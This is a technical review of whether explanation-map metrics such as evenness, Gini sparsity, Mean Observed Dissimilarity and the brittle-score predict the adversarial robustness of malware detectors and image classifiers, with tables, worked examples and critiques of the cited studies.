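The detectors represent each app by more than a million yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests permission to send text messages. Melis and colleagues let the attacker add features up to a budget of $\varepsilon$ but not remove any, because removing code can break the malware.

They used two datasets of apps, Drebin (121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious, from 2010 to 2012) and Tesseract (116,993 harmless and 12,735 malicious, from 2014 to 2016). They trained five classifiers on each: logistic regression, ridge regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM), the capped version of that SVM (Sec-SVM), and a nonlinear SVM with an RBF kernel. Sec-SVM detected slightly less of the unmodified malware than the others, but an attacker had to add more than 20 features on average to fool it.

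The table gives the correlation between $\mathcal{E}_1$ and $\mathcal{R}$ across individual apps, separately for each classifier. The maps come from Integrated Gradients except in the last row.

| Classifier | Drebin, Pearson | Drebin, Kendall | Tesseract, Pearson | Tesseract, Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
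| Linear SVM | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| RBF SVM | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| RBF SVM, plain gradient | 0.04 | 0.32 | −0.78 | −0.45 |

With Integrated Gradients, the correlation is always positive, but for the linear classifiers it is much weaker on Tesseract, the newer dataset. Ridge regression shows hardly any relation there, with a Pearson correlation of 0.10 for $\mathcal{E}_2$. The paper's text gives all p-values on Tesseract as below 0.01, but its table does not support this for ridge regression.

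These figures show which apps are easier to disguise from a given detector, but choosing a detector requires comparing detectors. Melis and colleagues therefore also compared evenness with the average detection rate when the attacker added 1 to 50 features, and again found a significant relation for most combinations. However, they tested only five kinds of classifier, and the most robust had been designed to have even weights.

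Two of their examples show that a more even explanation doesn't always mean the attacker has to add more features. One app secretly sends text messages to premium-rate numbers. Its most important feature had 10.35% of the total importance for the RBF SVM, while the top ten features for Sec-SVM had between 3.39% and 3.51% each. Sec-SVM's $\mathcal{E}_1$ on this app was 0.73, and the attacker had to add 31 features. On a second app, Sec-SVM's $\mathcal{E}_1$ was only 0.63, yet the attacker had to add 39. The published percentages imply that $m$, presumably the number of features in each app, was 43 for the first app and about 204 for the second. The metrics divide by $m$, so a verdict that rests equally on 43 features gets the same score of 1 as one that rests equally on 204. The metrics also don't include the margin, which is another factor in how many changes the attacker needs.

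### Multiplying the gradient by the input

Gradient\*Input multiplies the derivative of the detector's score with respect to each feature by that feature's value, $r_i = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. For a linear classifier, Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gives the same map, so the two methods differ for only one of the five classifiers.

The gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector, which is the same for every app. Its evenness is therefore constant and cannot correlate with anything, so the plain gradient could not have passed this test for four of the five classifiers, which are linear. Multiplying the gradient by the input produces a map that varies from app to app and sets the value of every absent feature to zero. Without this step, a map for an app with 43 features would spread importance over a million others that did not contribute to its score.

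However, Gradient\*Input gives absent features a value of zero, and these are the only features that an attacker limited to adding features can change. Suppose a linear detector has weights $(3,3,3,-10)$ and no bias, and flags an app as malware if its score is positive. A malicious app with only the first three features scores 9, and its Gradient\*Input values are perfectly even over the features present. Adding just the fourth feature lowers the score to −1, and the app evades detection. The plain gradient would have revealed this weakness because it includes the fourth feature's weight of −10.

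Melis and colleagues also describe computing maps for the manipulated apps. Those maps include the added features, but computing them requires running the attack, and the main advantage claimed for the score is that it avoids attacks. The correlation with maps of unmodified apps must be indirect, perhaps because classifiers treat present and absent features similarly.

### Sparser maps in robust image classifiers

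For image classifiers, researchers have found the opposite relation. Vora and Samala compared LIME maps of an ordinary and an adversarially trained MNIST network and judged by eye that the robust network's maps were sharper and sparser, with fewer regions of noticeable importance.

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, measured sparsity with the Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality. It is 0 for an even map and approaches 1 as importance concentrates on one of many pixels. As usually defined, the Gini index is related to the first evenness metric, $\mathcal{E}_1$, by $G = \frac{m-1}{m}(1-\mathcal{E}_1)$, where $m$ is the number of pixels. For a map with thousands of pixels, $G$ is almost equal to $1-\mathcal{E}_1$, so the image and malware studies measured essentially the same quantity, but the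 Gini index rises as the evenness metric falls.

Adversarial training with an L-infinity budget raised the average Gini index of Integrated Gradients by 0.06 on MNIST and by 0.081 on CIFAR-10. Chalasani and colleagues also trained networks with an L1 penalty on the weights, a standard way to obtain sparse models, but this raised the index by only 0.004 on MNIST and 0.022 on CIFAR-10. For linear spam detectors, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.17 for adversarial training and 0.15 for the penalty. A linear model's weights are its gradient, but in a deep network the gradient combines the weights of many layers, so sparse weights need not produce a sparse map.

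Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) confirmed the effect in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* with measurements on 1,000 images per dataset. ImageNette, the third dataset in the table, consists of ten easy ImageNet classes. Each cell gives the value for ordinary training, then for adversarial training.

| Dataset | Gini index, logit gradient | Gini index, Integrated Gradients | Accuracy under PGD |
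|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.83 | 9.5%, 67.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49, 0.68 | 0.61, 0.71 | 4.8%, 54.3% |
| ImageNette | 0.51, 0.53 | 0.63, 0.66 | 1.6%, 12.2% |

The robust network has the sparser maps in all six comparisons, so someone who applied the rule from malware detection would choose the fragile network every time. The difference in sparsity is small on ImageNette, where Bhusal and colleagues trained with a budget of 1/255, compared with 0.1 (about 25/255) on the other two datasets.

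### Why the attack norm reverses the relation

The reversal follows from the type of budget the attacker has. Consider a linear score $\langle w,x\rangle + b$ whose features lie between 0 and 1. An attacker who may change $k$ features by any amount within that range can lower the score by at most the sum of the $k$ largest absolute weights, so concentrating the weights makes the score more vulnerable. An attacker with an L-infinity budget $\varepsilon$ can lower it by at most the first-order bound, $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which depends on the total absolute weight and not on how it is spread.

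Let the input be $(1,1,1,1)$. One classifier has weights $(2,2,2,2)$ and a bias of −5, and another has weights $(5,1,0,0)$ and a bias of −3. Both give a score of 3, and the prediction changes when the score falls below zero.

| Measure | Weights (2,2,2,2) | Weights (5,1,0,0) |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{E}_1$ | 1 | 0.11 |
| $\mathcal{E}_2$ | 1 | 0.30 |
| Features to change | 2 | 1 |
| L2 radius | 0.75 | 0.59 |
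| L-infinity radius | 0.375 | 0.5 |

The even classifier keeps its prediction when any single feature is changed, while setting the first feature to 0 changes the concentrated classifier's prediction. If the attacker can instead lower every feature by 0.4, the even classifier's score falls by 3.2 and its prediction changes, but the concentrated classifier's score falls by only 2.4. The even classifier is more robust under an L2 budget in this example, so the reversal does not apply to all image attacks.

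Concentrating the weights does not by itself protect against L-infinity attacks. A classifier with weights $(8,0,0,0)$ and a bias of −5 also gives a score of 3, and its L-infinity radius is 0.375, the same as for the even weights, because the total weight is 8 in both cases. The sparse maps of robust networks are therefore better understood as a by-product of training that keeps the total weight small.

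Chalasani and colleagues derived how this by-product arises in a linear model. They shifted each feature so that its averages for the two classes are equally far from zero, on opposite sides. This distance is the feature's strength. If a feature is independent of the others once the class is known, and $\varepsilon$ exceeds its strength, a step of adversarial training shrinks its weight on average. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adversarial training pushes the weight of a feature with strength 0.05 towards zero, while a feature with strength 0.3 can keep a large weight. Ordinary training has no such threshold, so many weak features keep noticeable weights.

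*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) extends the argument to neural networks, where L-infinity adversarial training acts as a penalty on the average L1 norm of the input gradient. Its experiments confirm that this norm falls and show that, as the training budget shrinks, the maps approach a sparse map instead of the noisy one that ordinary training produces. A sparse map may then indicate adversarial training, but not how large a perturbation the network can withstand.

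Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, applied the same duality to both kinds of attack. Against an attacker with an L1 budget, which for yes-or-no features limits the number of changes, the best penalty on a linear classifier is the L-infinity norm of its weights. This penalty limits the largest weight and so makes the weights more even. Against an L-infinity attacker, the best penalty is the L1 norm, which makes the weights sparse. In tests on spam and malicious PDF files, the SVM with the L-infinity penalty held up best against attacks on few features. In an example where a handwritten 9 was altered to pass for an 8, this SVM was also more secure when the attacker concentrated the changes on few pixels, while an ordinary SVM was more secure against an L2 attack. Evenness can therefore help with images too, if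 the attacker changes only a few pixels.

The calculations are exact only for linear models. For deep networks, Chalasani et al. and Bhusal et al. found that L-infinity adversarial training makes maps sparser, but neither study tested whether networks with more even maps better withstand attacks on a few pixels. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, come closest to controlling the relation by choosing the norm of the training attack to produce maps with a desired structure, such as importance concentrated in groups of pixels.

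### Conditions for reading an evenness score

An evenness of 0.4 can be judged good or bad only after the user has chosen a threat model, meaning the norm, the budget and the changes the attacker may make. The permitted changes can matter even when the norm is right. On the PDF files, where the attacker could only increase feature values, Demontis and colleagues found a classifier that was more secure than the ordinary SVM despite having less even weights. They attributed this to the evenness formula, which assumes that the attacker can increase or decrease a feature's value.

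A zero in a list of app features means that a feature is absent, so ignoring it makes sense, but a zero in an image usually means black, which can be evidence for a class. Black backgrounds also make maps sparse, regardless of robustness, if the explanation method multiplies by the pixel values. Bhusal and colleagues measured a higher Gini index for Integrated Gradients on an ordinary Fashion-MNIST network (0.77) than on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network (0.71), although the Fashion-MNIST network was much less accurate under PGD (9.5% compared with 54.3%). Scores are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same images.

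Changing only the explanation method can reverse the correlation between evenness and robustness. For the RBF SVM on Tesseract, the correlation was 0.88 with Integrated Gradients and −0.78 with the plain gradient. Melis and colleagues limit their metrics to attacks that change only a few yes-or-no features, and leave a version for continuous data such as images to future work.

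## Scores based on how much the explanation changes under attack

A change score compares the explanation map of a clean image with the map of an attacked copy, whereas an evenness score needs only one map per image. The idea is that an attack causes a classifier to make mistakes by changing which parts of the image it relies on, so a robust model's maps should hardly change.

### Mean Observed Dissimilarity and Variation in Dissimilarity

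Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, proposed two such scores and tried them on face recognition. The first works as follows:

1. Attack every test image with the fast gradient sign method at a chosen budget.
2. Compute the Grad-CAM map of the clean image and of the attacked one.
3. Compare the two maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical maps and can fall to almost −1, and turn the result into a dissimilarity between 0 and 1.
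4. Average over the $N$ test images.

In symbols,

$$D_i = \frac{1-\mathrm{SSIM}_i}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{MOD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i.$$

The average dissimilarity is called the Mean Observed Dissimilarity (MOD), and a high value should indicate a fragile model. Two unrelated maps have an SSIM near 0, which gives a dissimilarity of about 0.5.

The second score, Variation in Dissimilarity or VID, measures how much the dissimilarity varies when the attacker uses $S$ different budgets. With $D_s$ for the dissimilarity at budget $s$ and $\bar D$ for the mean over the budgets,

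$$\mathrm{VID} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}(D_s-\bar D)^2}.$$

The paper describes VID as a variance, but the formula is a standard deviation. A low value should mean that the model is stable.

### Results on five face-recognition networks

Chakraborty and colleagues trained five networks to recognize 50 people from VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs. Three are deep (VGG16, ResNet50 and ResNet101) and two are wide (InceptionV3 and Xception). For the main comparison, they generated the attacked images using ResNet50 and tested all five networks on them. The budgets were 0.01, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1. The largest is about 25/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table gives accuracy in per cent and MOD at the smallest and largest budgets.

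| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 0.01 | Accuracy at 0.1 | MOD at 0.01 | MOD at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 91.89 | 91.55 | 89.86 | 0.099 | 0.127 |
| ResNet50 | 90.54 | 91.89 | 70.60 | 0.128 | 0.292 |
| ResNet101 | 90.87 | 92.22 | 61.82 | 0.085 | 0.262 |
| InceptionV3 | 88.51 | 88.51 | 25.33 | 0.161 | 0.296 |
| Xception | 92.56 | 92.56 | 56.41 | 0.162 | 0.280 |

At the largest budget, MOD puts eight of the ten possible pairs of networks in the same order as accuracy does. In a second run with preprocessed images, the accuracies differed somewhat and nine pairs agreed. But MOD is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a network loses. ResNet50 and InceptionV3 have almost the same MOD, although one still recognized 71% of the faces and the other only 25%. Chakraborty and colleagues observe that deep networks perform better than wide ones when their maps shift by a similar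 amount. At the smallest budget, the maps of all five networks changed noticeably, but no network lost more than 0.34 percentage points of accuracy.

The transferred attack also makes the ranking uncertain. The perturbations were made for ResNet50, so VGG16 may rank first because they don't work well on it. Chakraborty and colleagues examined only one face when they attacked each network directly, and those attacks fooled VGG16 and clearly shifted its maps.

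The published VID results are plots without values. Applying the formula to each network's MOD at the four budgets gives 0.011 for VGG16, 0.047 for Xception, 0.056 for InceptionV3, 0.063 for ResNet50 and 0.069 for ResNet101, though values for single images could differ. By these averages, ResNet101 is the least stable of the five, although it stayed far more accurate than InceptionV3. InceptionV3 scores better than ResNet101 because its maps had already changed a lot at the smallest budget and had less room to change further. VID measures only how much dissimilarity varies between budgets, so a model with a dissimilarity of 0.3 at every budget would have a perfect score of 0.

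### What the attack costs

Anyone who has attacked the test images can find the robust accuracy by counting the classifier's errors. MOD requires the same attack and then two Grad-CAM maps per image, so it always takes more computation than measuring robust accuracy. It also requires access to the model's internals, because Grad-CAM uses them. At best, MOD can supplement robust accuracy with information about how a model fails.

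MOD also inherits the weaknesses of the attack. For example, the fragile network that rounds every pixel value has an input gradient of zero, so the fast gradient sign method returns the clean image unchanged. Grad-CAM still works because it uses derivatives with respect to a late layer, but it produces the same map for both images, so the network's MOD is exactly 0.

### Similarity measures for maps

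SSIM compares the means, variances and covariance of two maps $a$ and $b$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma^2$ a variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Programs usually compute SSIM in small windows and average the results, so the score reflects local structure.

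Pearson's correlation stays the same when a map's scale or brightness changes. Kendall's tau, applied here to pixels instead of models, uses only the order of the values. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ most important pixels that both maps have in common. The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences, so it depends on scale. The table compares three altered maps with the original map $(4,3,2,1)$.

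| Map after the attack | L1 distance | Pearson | Kendall's tau | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 6, 4, 2) | 10 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| (3, 4, 1, 2) | 4 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 100% |
| (4, 1, 2, 3) | 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 50% |

The L1 distance is largest for the first map, although its heat map would look the same as the original. Top-2 overlap is the same for the first and second maps. All four measures compare maps pixel by pixel, so if a map's only bright pixel moves, each gives the same value whether the pixel moves one place or to the opposite corner.

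*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* scales both maps to length 1 and takes the L2 distance between them. If $\alpha$ is the angle between the maps, this distance is $2\sin(\alpha/2)$. The paper's reason for this choice is that people normalize maps before looking at them, so a change in direction matters more to viewers than a change in size. However, the size can be essential for judging the prediction.

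### Maps for the original class and the new class

A map explains the score of one class, and a successful attack changes the predicted class from $y$ to some other class $y'$. One can compare the maps for $y$ before and after the attack, the maps for $y'$ before and after it, or the map for $y$ before it with the map for $y'$ after it. A program that always explains the current prediction makes the last comparison. This mixes the effect of the perturbation with the effect of switching classes, because the maps for "monkey" and "fish" would differ even on the same unperturbed photograph. A score computed this way changes abruptly whenever the prediction changes, so some of its agreement with accuracy results from how it is computed. Chakraborty and colleagues do not state which class their maps explain.

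Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, argue for using both classes. In their example, an attack that turned a monkey into a fish weakened the monkey map and strengthened the fish map. With $I(x,c)$ for the map of class $c$ and $x'$ for the attacked image, they define the discrepancy

$$\mathcal{D}(x,x') = \tfrac12\Big(\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1 + \|I(x,y')-I(x',y')\|_1\Big).$$

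They prove that every successful attack satisfies

$$\mathcal{D}(x,x') \ge \tfrac12\big(z_y(x)-z_{y'}(x)\big),$$

provided that the values in each map add up to the logit of its class. The right side is half the margin on the clean image, and it doesn't depend on the perturbation.

This holds because the L1 distance between two maps is at least as large as the difference between their sums, which here is the change in the logit. The two distances therefore add up to at least $z_y(x)-z_y(x')$ plus $z_{y'}(x')-z_{y'}(x)$. This bound equals the margin on the clean image plus $z_{y'}(x')-z_y(x')$, and the last difference can't be negative if the model now predicts $y'$.

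Suppose the logits are 5 for monkey and 1 for fish, and an attack leaves the monkey logit at 5 but raises the fish logit to 5.1. The monkey map may not have changed, so a score that used only this map could miss the attack. But the values in the fish map must have changed by at least 4.1 in total. The discrepancy is then at least 2.05, just above half the margin of 4.

The condition holds for Integrated Gradients, where the baseline's output cancels in the comparison. It also holds for class activation mapping (CAM), the predecessor of Grad-CAM, in networks that average each feature map just before the final layer. It does not hold in general for Grad-CAM, which sets negative values to zero. The bound also does not apply to measures that ignore scale. If an attack multiplies every value in the monkey map by 0.5 and every value in the fish map by 2.6, the logits change from 5 and 1 to 2.5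 and 2.6. The prediction changes, but Pearson's correlation between the original and attacked versions of each map is 1. SSIM is also 1 if each map is first rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as is usual for display.

The bound works in only one direction, because an attack can change the map greatly without harming the prediction. For example, a map can change from $(4,1)$ to $(1,4)$, an L1 distance of 6, while its sum and therefore the logit stay at 5. The raw discrepancy also can't be compared between models with logits on different scales, since multiplying all logits by 10 makes the bound ten times as large without making the model more robust.

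### Training networks to keep their maps

Boopathy and colleagues also tried to make networks robust by stabilizing their explanation maps. At each training step, they searched for the perturbation within the budget that changed the CAM maps most, and penalized that change. The attacker's target class is unknown during training, so the penalty covered all the wrong classes, weighted by the probabilities the network assigned them on the perturbed image. They computed the classification loss only on clean images.

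The table gives accuracy in per cent under a 200-step PGD attack on 200 test images. The last column gives Kendall's tau between the maps for the true class before and after a separate attack designed only to change the map.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 | MNIST accuracy at 0.3 | MNIST map agreement at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.0 | 0.0 | −0.09 |
| Map penalty, true class only | 6.5 | 12.5 | 0.69 |
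| Map penalty, all classes | 27.0 | 79.0 | 0.91 |
| Adversarial training | 17.0 | 89.0 | 0.86 |

Keeping the maps of all classes stable protected the predictions, while keeping only the true class's map stable mostly did not, as the bound would suggest. The apparent advantage over adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is less convincing. The adversarially trained network in that comparison reached only 17%, far below the 42% that a small adversarially trained network reached in tests by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, so it was probably poorly trained. The attack in the table also relies on gradients alone, although Boopathy and colleagues did check for two common symptoms of gradient masking.

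The MNIST results cover ten training methods, enough for a rough test of map agreement as a score. Map agreement ranks 28 of the 45 pairs of networks in the same order as robust accuracy. Most of these matches come from separating three fragile networks from seven with robust accuracies between 79% and 89%. Among those seven, only 4 of 21 pairs match, because the networks trained to keep their maps unchanged had the most stable maps but slightly lower robust accuracy. With 200 test images, some of these small differences in accuracy may be due to chance.

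### Attacks that move the map but not the prediction

An attacker can treat the map as a target in its own right. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, sort attacks by what the attacker wants to happen to each output:

| Attack | Prediction | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | Change | Ignore |
| Explanation-preserving | Change | Keep |
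| Prediction-preserving | Keep | Change |
| Dual | Change | Change |

All but the first use PGD to minimize a combined loss, $(1-\gamma)L_{\text{pred}} + \gamma L_{\text{expl}}$, where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the map term. In a prediction-preserving attack, $L_{\text{pred}}$ is low when the perturbed image keeps the correct label. $L_{\text{expl}}$ is low when the map is far from the original or close to one the attacker has chosen, such as a plain square. The attacker changes only the image, not the model's weights.

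The Karlsruhe group attacked Grad-CAM maps of small residual networks for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They measured the change in the maps by the mean squared error. An explanation-preserving attack reduced accuracy to 0% with an average change of just 0.001. A dual attack on the same networks also reduced accuracy to 0%, but with a change of 0.339. The amount of change therefore depends on the attacker's aim as much as on the model. Chakraborty and colleagues used an attack that ignores the map, so their scores measure a side effect that a more careful attacker could have suppressed. (The bound on the discrepancy does not forbid this, because it does not apply to Grad-CAM.)

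One defence that the Karlsruhe group tested was a form of adversarial training that penalises map changes. Even in networks trained this way against prediction-preserving attacks, such attacks still changed the maps by 0.303 on average. Accuracy under these attacks was 100% because they push every image towards its correct label.

### The dispute over classification robustness and explanation robustness

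A change score could still be useful if stable maps and stable predictions usually went together. The Karlsruhe results seem to support such a link. Ordinary adversarial training, which ignores the maps, defended better overall than the methods designed to protect them. The maps of adversarially trained networks changed by at most 0.023 under attacks that preserved the prediction and pushed the map as far as possible from the original. Attacks that tried to turn the map into a square never succeeded. The versions of adversarial training that also attack the maps took about six times as long.

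The defences also lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 22 percentage points. The three ordinary kinds of adversarial training lowered it by roughly 12 to 17 points, from at least 91.57% to between 74.6% and 79.8%. Hahnemann and colleagues tested only one small architecture on one dataset, and they say they don't know why adversarial training protects the maps.

Chen and colleagues dispute that explanation robustness and classification robustness are strongly correlated. They used attacks to push one image's map towards another's, then measured the squared distance left between the two maps. A large distance counts as high explanation robustness. To separate the two kinds of robustness, they added the term $\lambda\|I(x+\zeta)-I(x)\|_2^2$ to adversarial training, where $\zeta$ is random noise. A positive $\lambda$ discourages changes in the map, and a negative $\lambda$ encourages them. The table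 shows the results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with maps computed by multiplying the gradient by the input. Distances are in units of $10^{-7}$, and the last column is the end distance divided by the start distance.

| Training | Robust accuracy | Distance before attack | Distance after attack | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 10.4 | 6.2 | 60% |
| Adversarial | 35.11% | 16.9 | 6.9 | 41% |
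| Adversarial, positive $\lambda$ | 35.25% | 3.6 | 1.3 | 36% |
| Adversarial, negative $\lambda$ | 34.86% | 19.0 | 7.6 | 40% |

The three adversarially trained networks have nearly the same robust accuracy, but the distance after the attack varies by a factor of six. By this measure, the network with positive $\lambda$ has less stable explanations than the ordinary network. Chen and colleagues conclude that neither kind of robustness ensures the other.

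The last column weakens this conclusion. The attack removed about the same share of the distance in all three adversarially trained networks, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the final distances differ mainly because the starting distances did. Halving every value in every map would divide the squared distance by four without changing how the maps look. The term with positive $\lambda$ rewards this shrinkage, so the network may simply have maps with smaller values.

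But the shares don't support a strong correlation either. In the small network, the attack left 41% of the distance after adversarial training and 60% after ordinary training. In a ResNet-18 the order was reversed, with 68% and 44% left respectively. When Chen and colleagues varied the strength of another form of adversarial training, robust accuracy rose from 0% to 34.87% and the final distance almost doubled. The starting distance grew by nearly the same factor, so the share left rose only from 60% to 62%.

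These studies used different maps, targets and measures, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Adversarial training usually makes Grad-CAM maps harder to manipulate, but a stable map is not reliable evidence that the training has made the predictions robust.

### Input-side and output-side stability

The derivatives involved suggest why the two kinds of stability can separate. A prediction is stable if the margin is large compared with the gradient. A gradient map is stable if the gradient itself changes little, which depends on the curvature. Bhusal and colleagues work this out for a single-layer model $f(x) = H(\langle w,x\rangle)$ with a smooth activation function $H$:

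$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|_2 \le \sup_t|H''(t)|\;\|w\|_2^2\;\|x'-x\|_2.$$

If $H$ is linear, its second derivative is zero and the gradient map never changes, however close the image is to the decision boundary.

They also distinguish two ways to measure stability. One, input-side stability, is how much the map changes when the image changes. They measured it by the SSIM between maps of clean and noisy images with the same predicted label, and adversarial training improved this stability on all three of their datasets. The noise was random, so this does not show how stable the maps would be under attack.

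Output-side stability compares the change in the map with the change in the logits. With $\phi(x)$ for the map, their measure is

$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\big(\phi(x)-\phi(x')\big)/\phi(x)\right\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\,\epsilon_{\min}\big)},$$

where the division in the numerator is pixel by pixel, $x'$ ranges over nearby images with the same predicted label, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Lower values are better. For logit gradients, adversarial training raised ROS from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on ImageNette. It also rose for Integrated Gradients on all three datasets. Bhusal and colleagues therefore see a trade-off: adversarial training makes maps more stable under noise, but they change more for a given change in the logits.

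Some of this trade-off may come from the formula. Suppose a small perturbation changes an ordinary network's map by 40% and its logits by 4, and a robust network's map by 20% and its logits by 1. The robust network is more stable in both outputs, but its ratio of map change to logit change is 0.2, while the ordinary network's is 0.1. Dividing by $\phi(x)$ also inflates changes at pixels with values near zero, which are more common in the sparse maps of adversarially trained networks.

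Adding a layer that blurs the internal feature maps lowered ROS on Fashion-MNIST from 13.12 to 11.77, while accuracy under PGD fell from 67.7% to 66.8%. The explanation maps therefore became more stable without the classifier becoming more robust.

### Constant maps and collapsed accuracy

A poor classifier can get the best possible MOD. If a model's map is the same array $m$ for every image, the SSIM between the clean and attacked maps is always 1, so every dissimilarity is 0 and both MOD and VID are 0, even if the attack changes every prediction. The map of a two-class linear classifier is constant in this way if it is the plain gradient of the classifier's score, because that gradient is the classifier's weight vector.

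In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, a ResNet-50 trained on ten ImageNet classes had 77% accuracy and a map sensitivity of 0.61, where 0 means that attacks can't change the map's direction. Replacing the network's ReLUs with a smoother function after training reduced the sensitivity to 0.00, the best value in the comparison, but also reduced accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing. The paper warns that maps may be most robust only once accuracy has collapsed, and it reports accuracy beside every sensitivity.

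The same comparison includes a network trained normally but with a larger learning rate, which had 83% accuracy and a sensitivity of 0.10. An adversarially trained network had 78% accuracy and a sensitivity of 0.21. A change score based on this sensitivity would rank the first network higher, although its training included no attacked images.

Hahnemann and colleagues guard against constant maps by also comparing each defended network's clean maps with those of the same network before the defence. A network that produced the same map for every image would do badly on this comparison. But the method needs an earlier version of the same network as a reference, so it does not help rank unrelated models.

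The discrepancy of Boopathy and colleagues offers another safeguard. If the values in each map add up to the logit of its class, a model can have constant maps for all classes only if its logits are constant too. Such a model gives every image the same label, so no perturbation can change its decision, and its accuracy on ten equally common classes is 10%.

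## How the scores compare with attack-based measurements

An explanation-based score can help someone choose a classifier only if it ranks models in roughly the same order as a strong attack does. Few papers report both measurements for the same models, and most of those cover ten models or fewer.

### What a fair comparison needs

Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings of $n$ models agree. Let $C$ be the number of pairs of models that both measures put in the same order, and $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders. Then

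$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. A tied pair counts towards neither $C$ nor $D$, so ties pull tau towards 0.

The result depends heavily on which models are included. Suppose a score separates five ordinary models from five robust ones but orders the models within each group at random. It orders all 25 mixed pairs correctly and, on average, half of the other 20, so its average tau is $25/45 \approx 0.56$. The score is useless for choosing among the robust models, even though this tau looks respectable. A fair comparison therefore needs one tau for all models and another for the robust models alone.

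Comparing the scores with attack-based measurements requires many models, because a score unrelated to robustness will put three models in the right order one time in six. With ten models, Kendall's tau for such a score falls between −0.49 and 0.49 in about 95% of cases. With 98 models, the range narrows to between −0.13 and 0.13.

How well a score agrees with measured robustness depends on the attack as well as the score. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) ranked one collection of models under two attack protocols and found a rank correlation of only 0.64 between them. Average robustness was 0.2 under the weaker protocol and 0.04 under AutoAttack, where nearly all the models collapsed. A score that ranked the models exactly as the weaker protocol did would therefore have a rank correlation of only 0.64 with AutoAttack. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared robust accuracy with scores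 on many vision benchmarks and found that some of the correlations changed considerably as the attack budget grew. The score should therefore suit the norm and budget of the attack, and both measurements should use the same kind of images.

### The brittle-score on leaderboard models

Vora and Samala computed the brittle-score, the average size of a model's LIME weights, for models from RobustBench and took the models' robust accuracies from its leaderboard. A lower brittle-score is meant to indicate a more robust model.

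| Dataset | Training | Robust accuracy (%) | Brittle-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.6028 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 41.44 | 0.5984 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 49.25 | 0.5962 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 56.17 | 0.5960 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 60.27 | 0.5960 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 66.56 | 0.5956 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 3.95 | 0.6073 |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust | 18.95 | 0.6012 |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust | 28.5 | 0.5992 |
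| CIFAR-100 | Robust | 30.03 | 0.5984 |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust | 36.88 | 0.5977 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.74341 |
| ImageNet | Robust | 26.24 | 0.74314 |
| ImageNet | Robust | 29.22 | 0.74312 |
| ImageNet | Robust | 38.14 | 0.74309 |

On CIFAR-10, the score ranks 14 of the 15 pairs of models correctly and ties on the other, so tau is 0.93. For the five robust models alone, it ranks nine of the ten pairs correctly, so tau is 0.90. On CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and ImageNet, tau is 1 with or without the ordinary model.

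If the score were unrelated to robustness, it would agree this well with the attack-based measurements for the robust models on all three datasets about once in 8,640 attempts. That calculation assumes that nobody chose the models with the result in mind, and Vora and Samala do not explain how they selected the twelve robust ones.

The score separates ordinary from robust models much more clearly than robust models from one another. On CIFAR-10, more than half of the total drop in score occurs between the ordinary model and the least robust of the other five. Between robust accuracies of 49.25% and 66.56%, the score changes by only 0.0006.

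### Sampling error in the brittle-score

Vora and Samala scored the ImageNet models on 100 images and published no error bars. The two closest models differ by 0.00002, which would be meaningful only if the scores varied very little from image to image.

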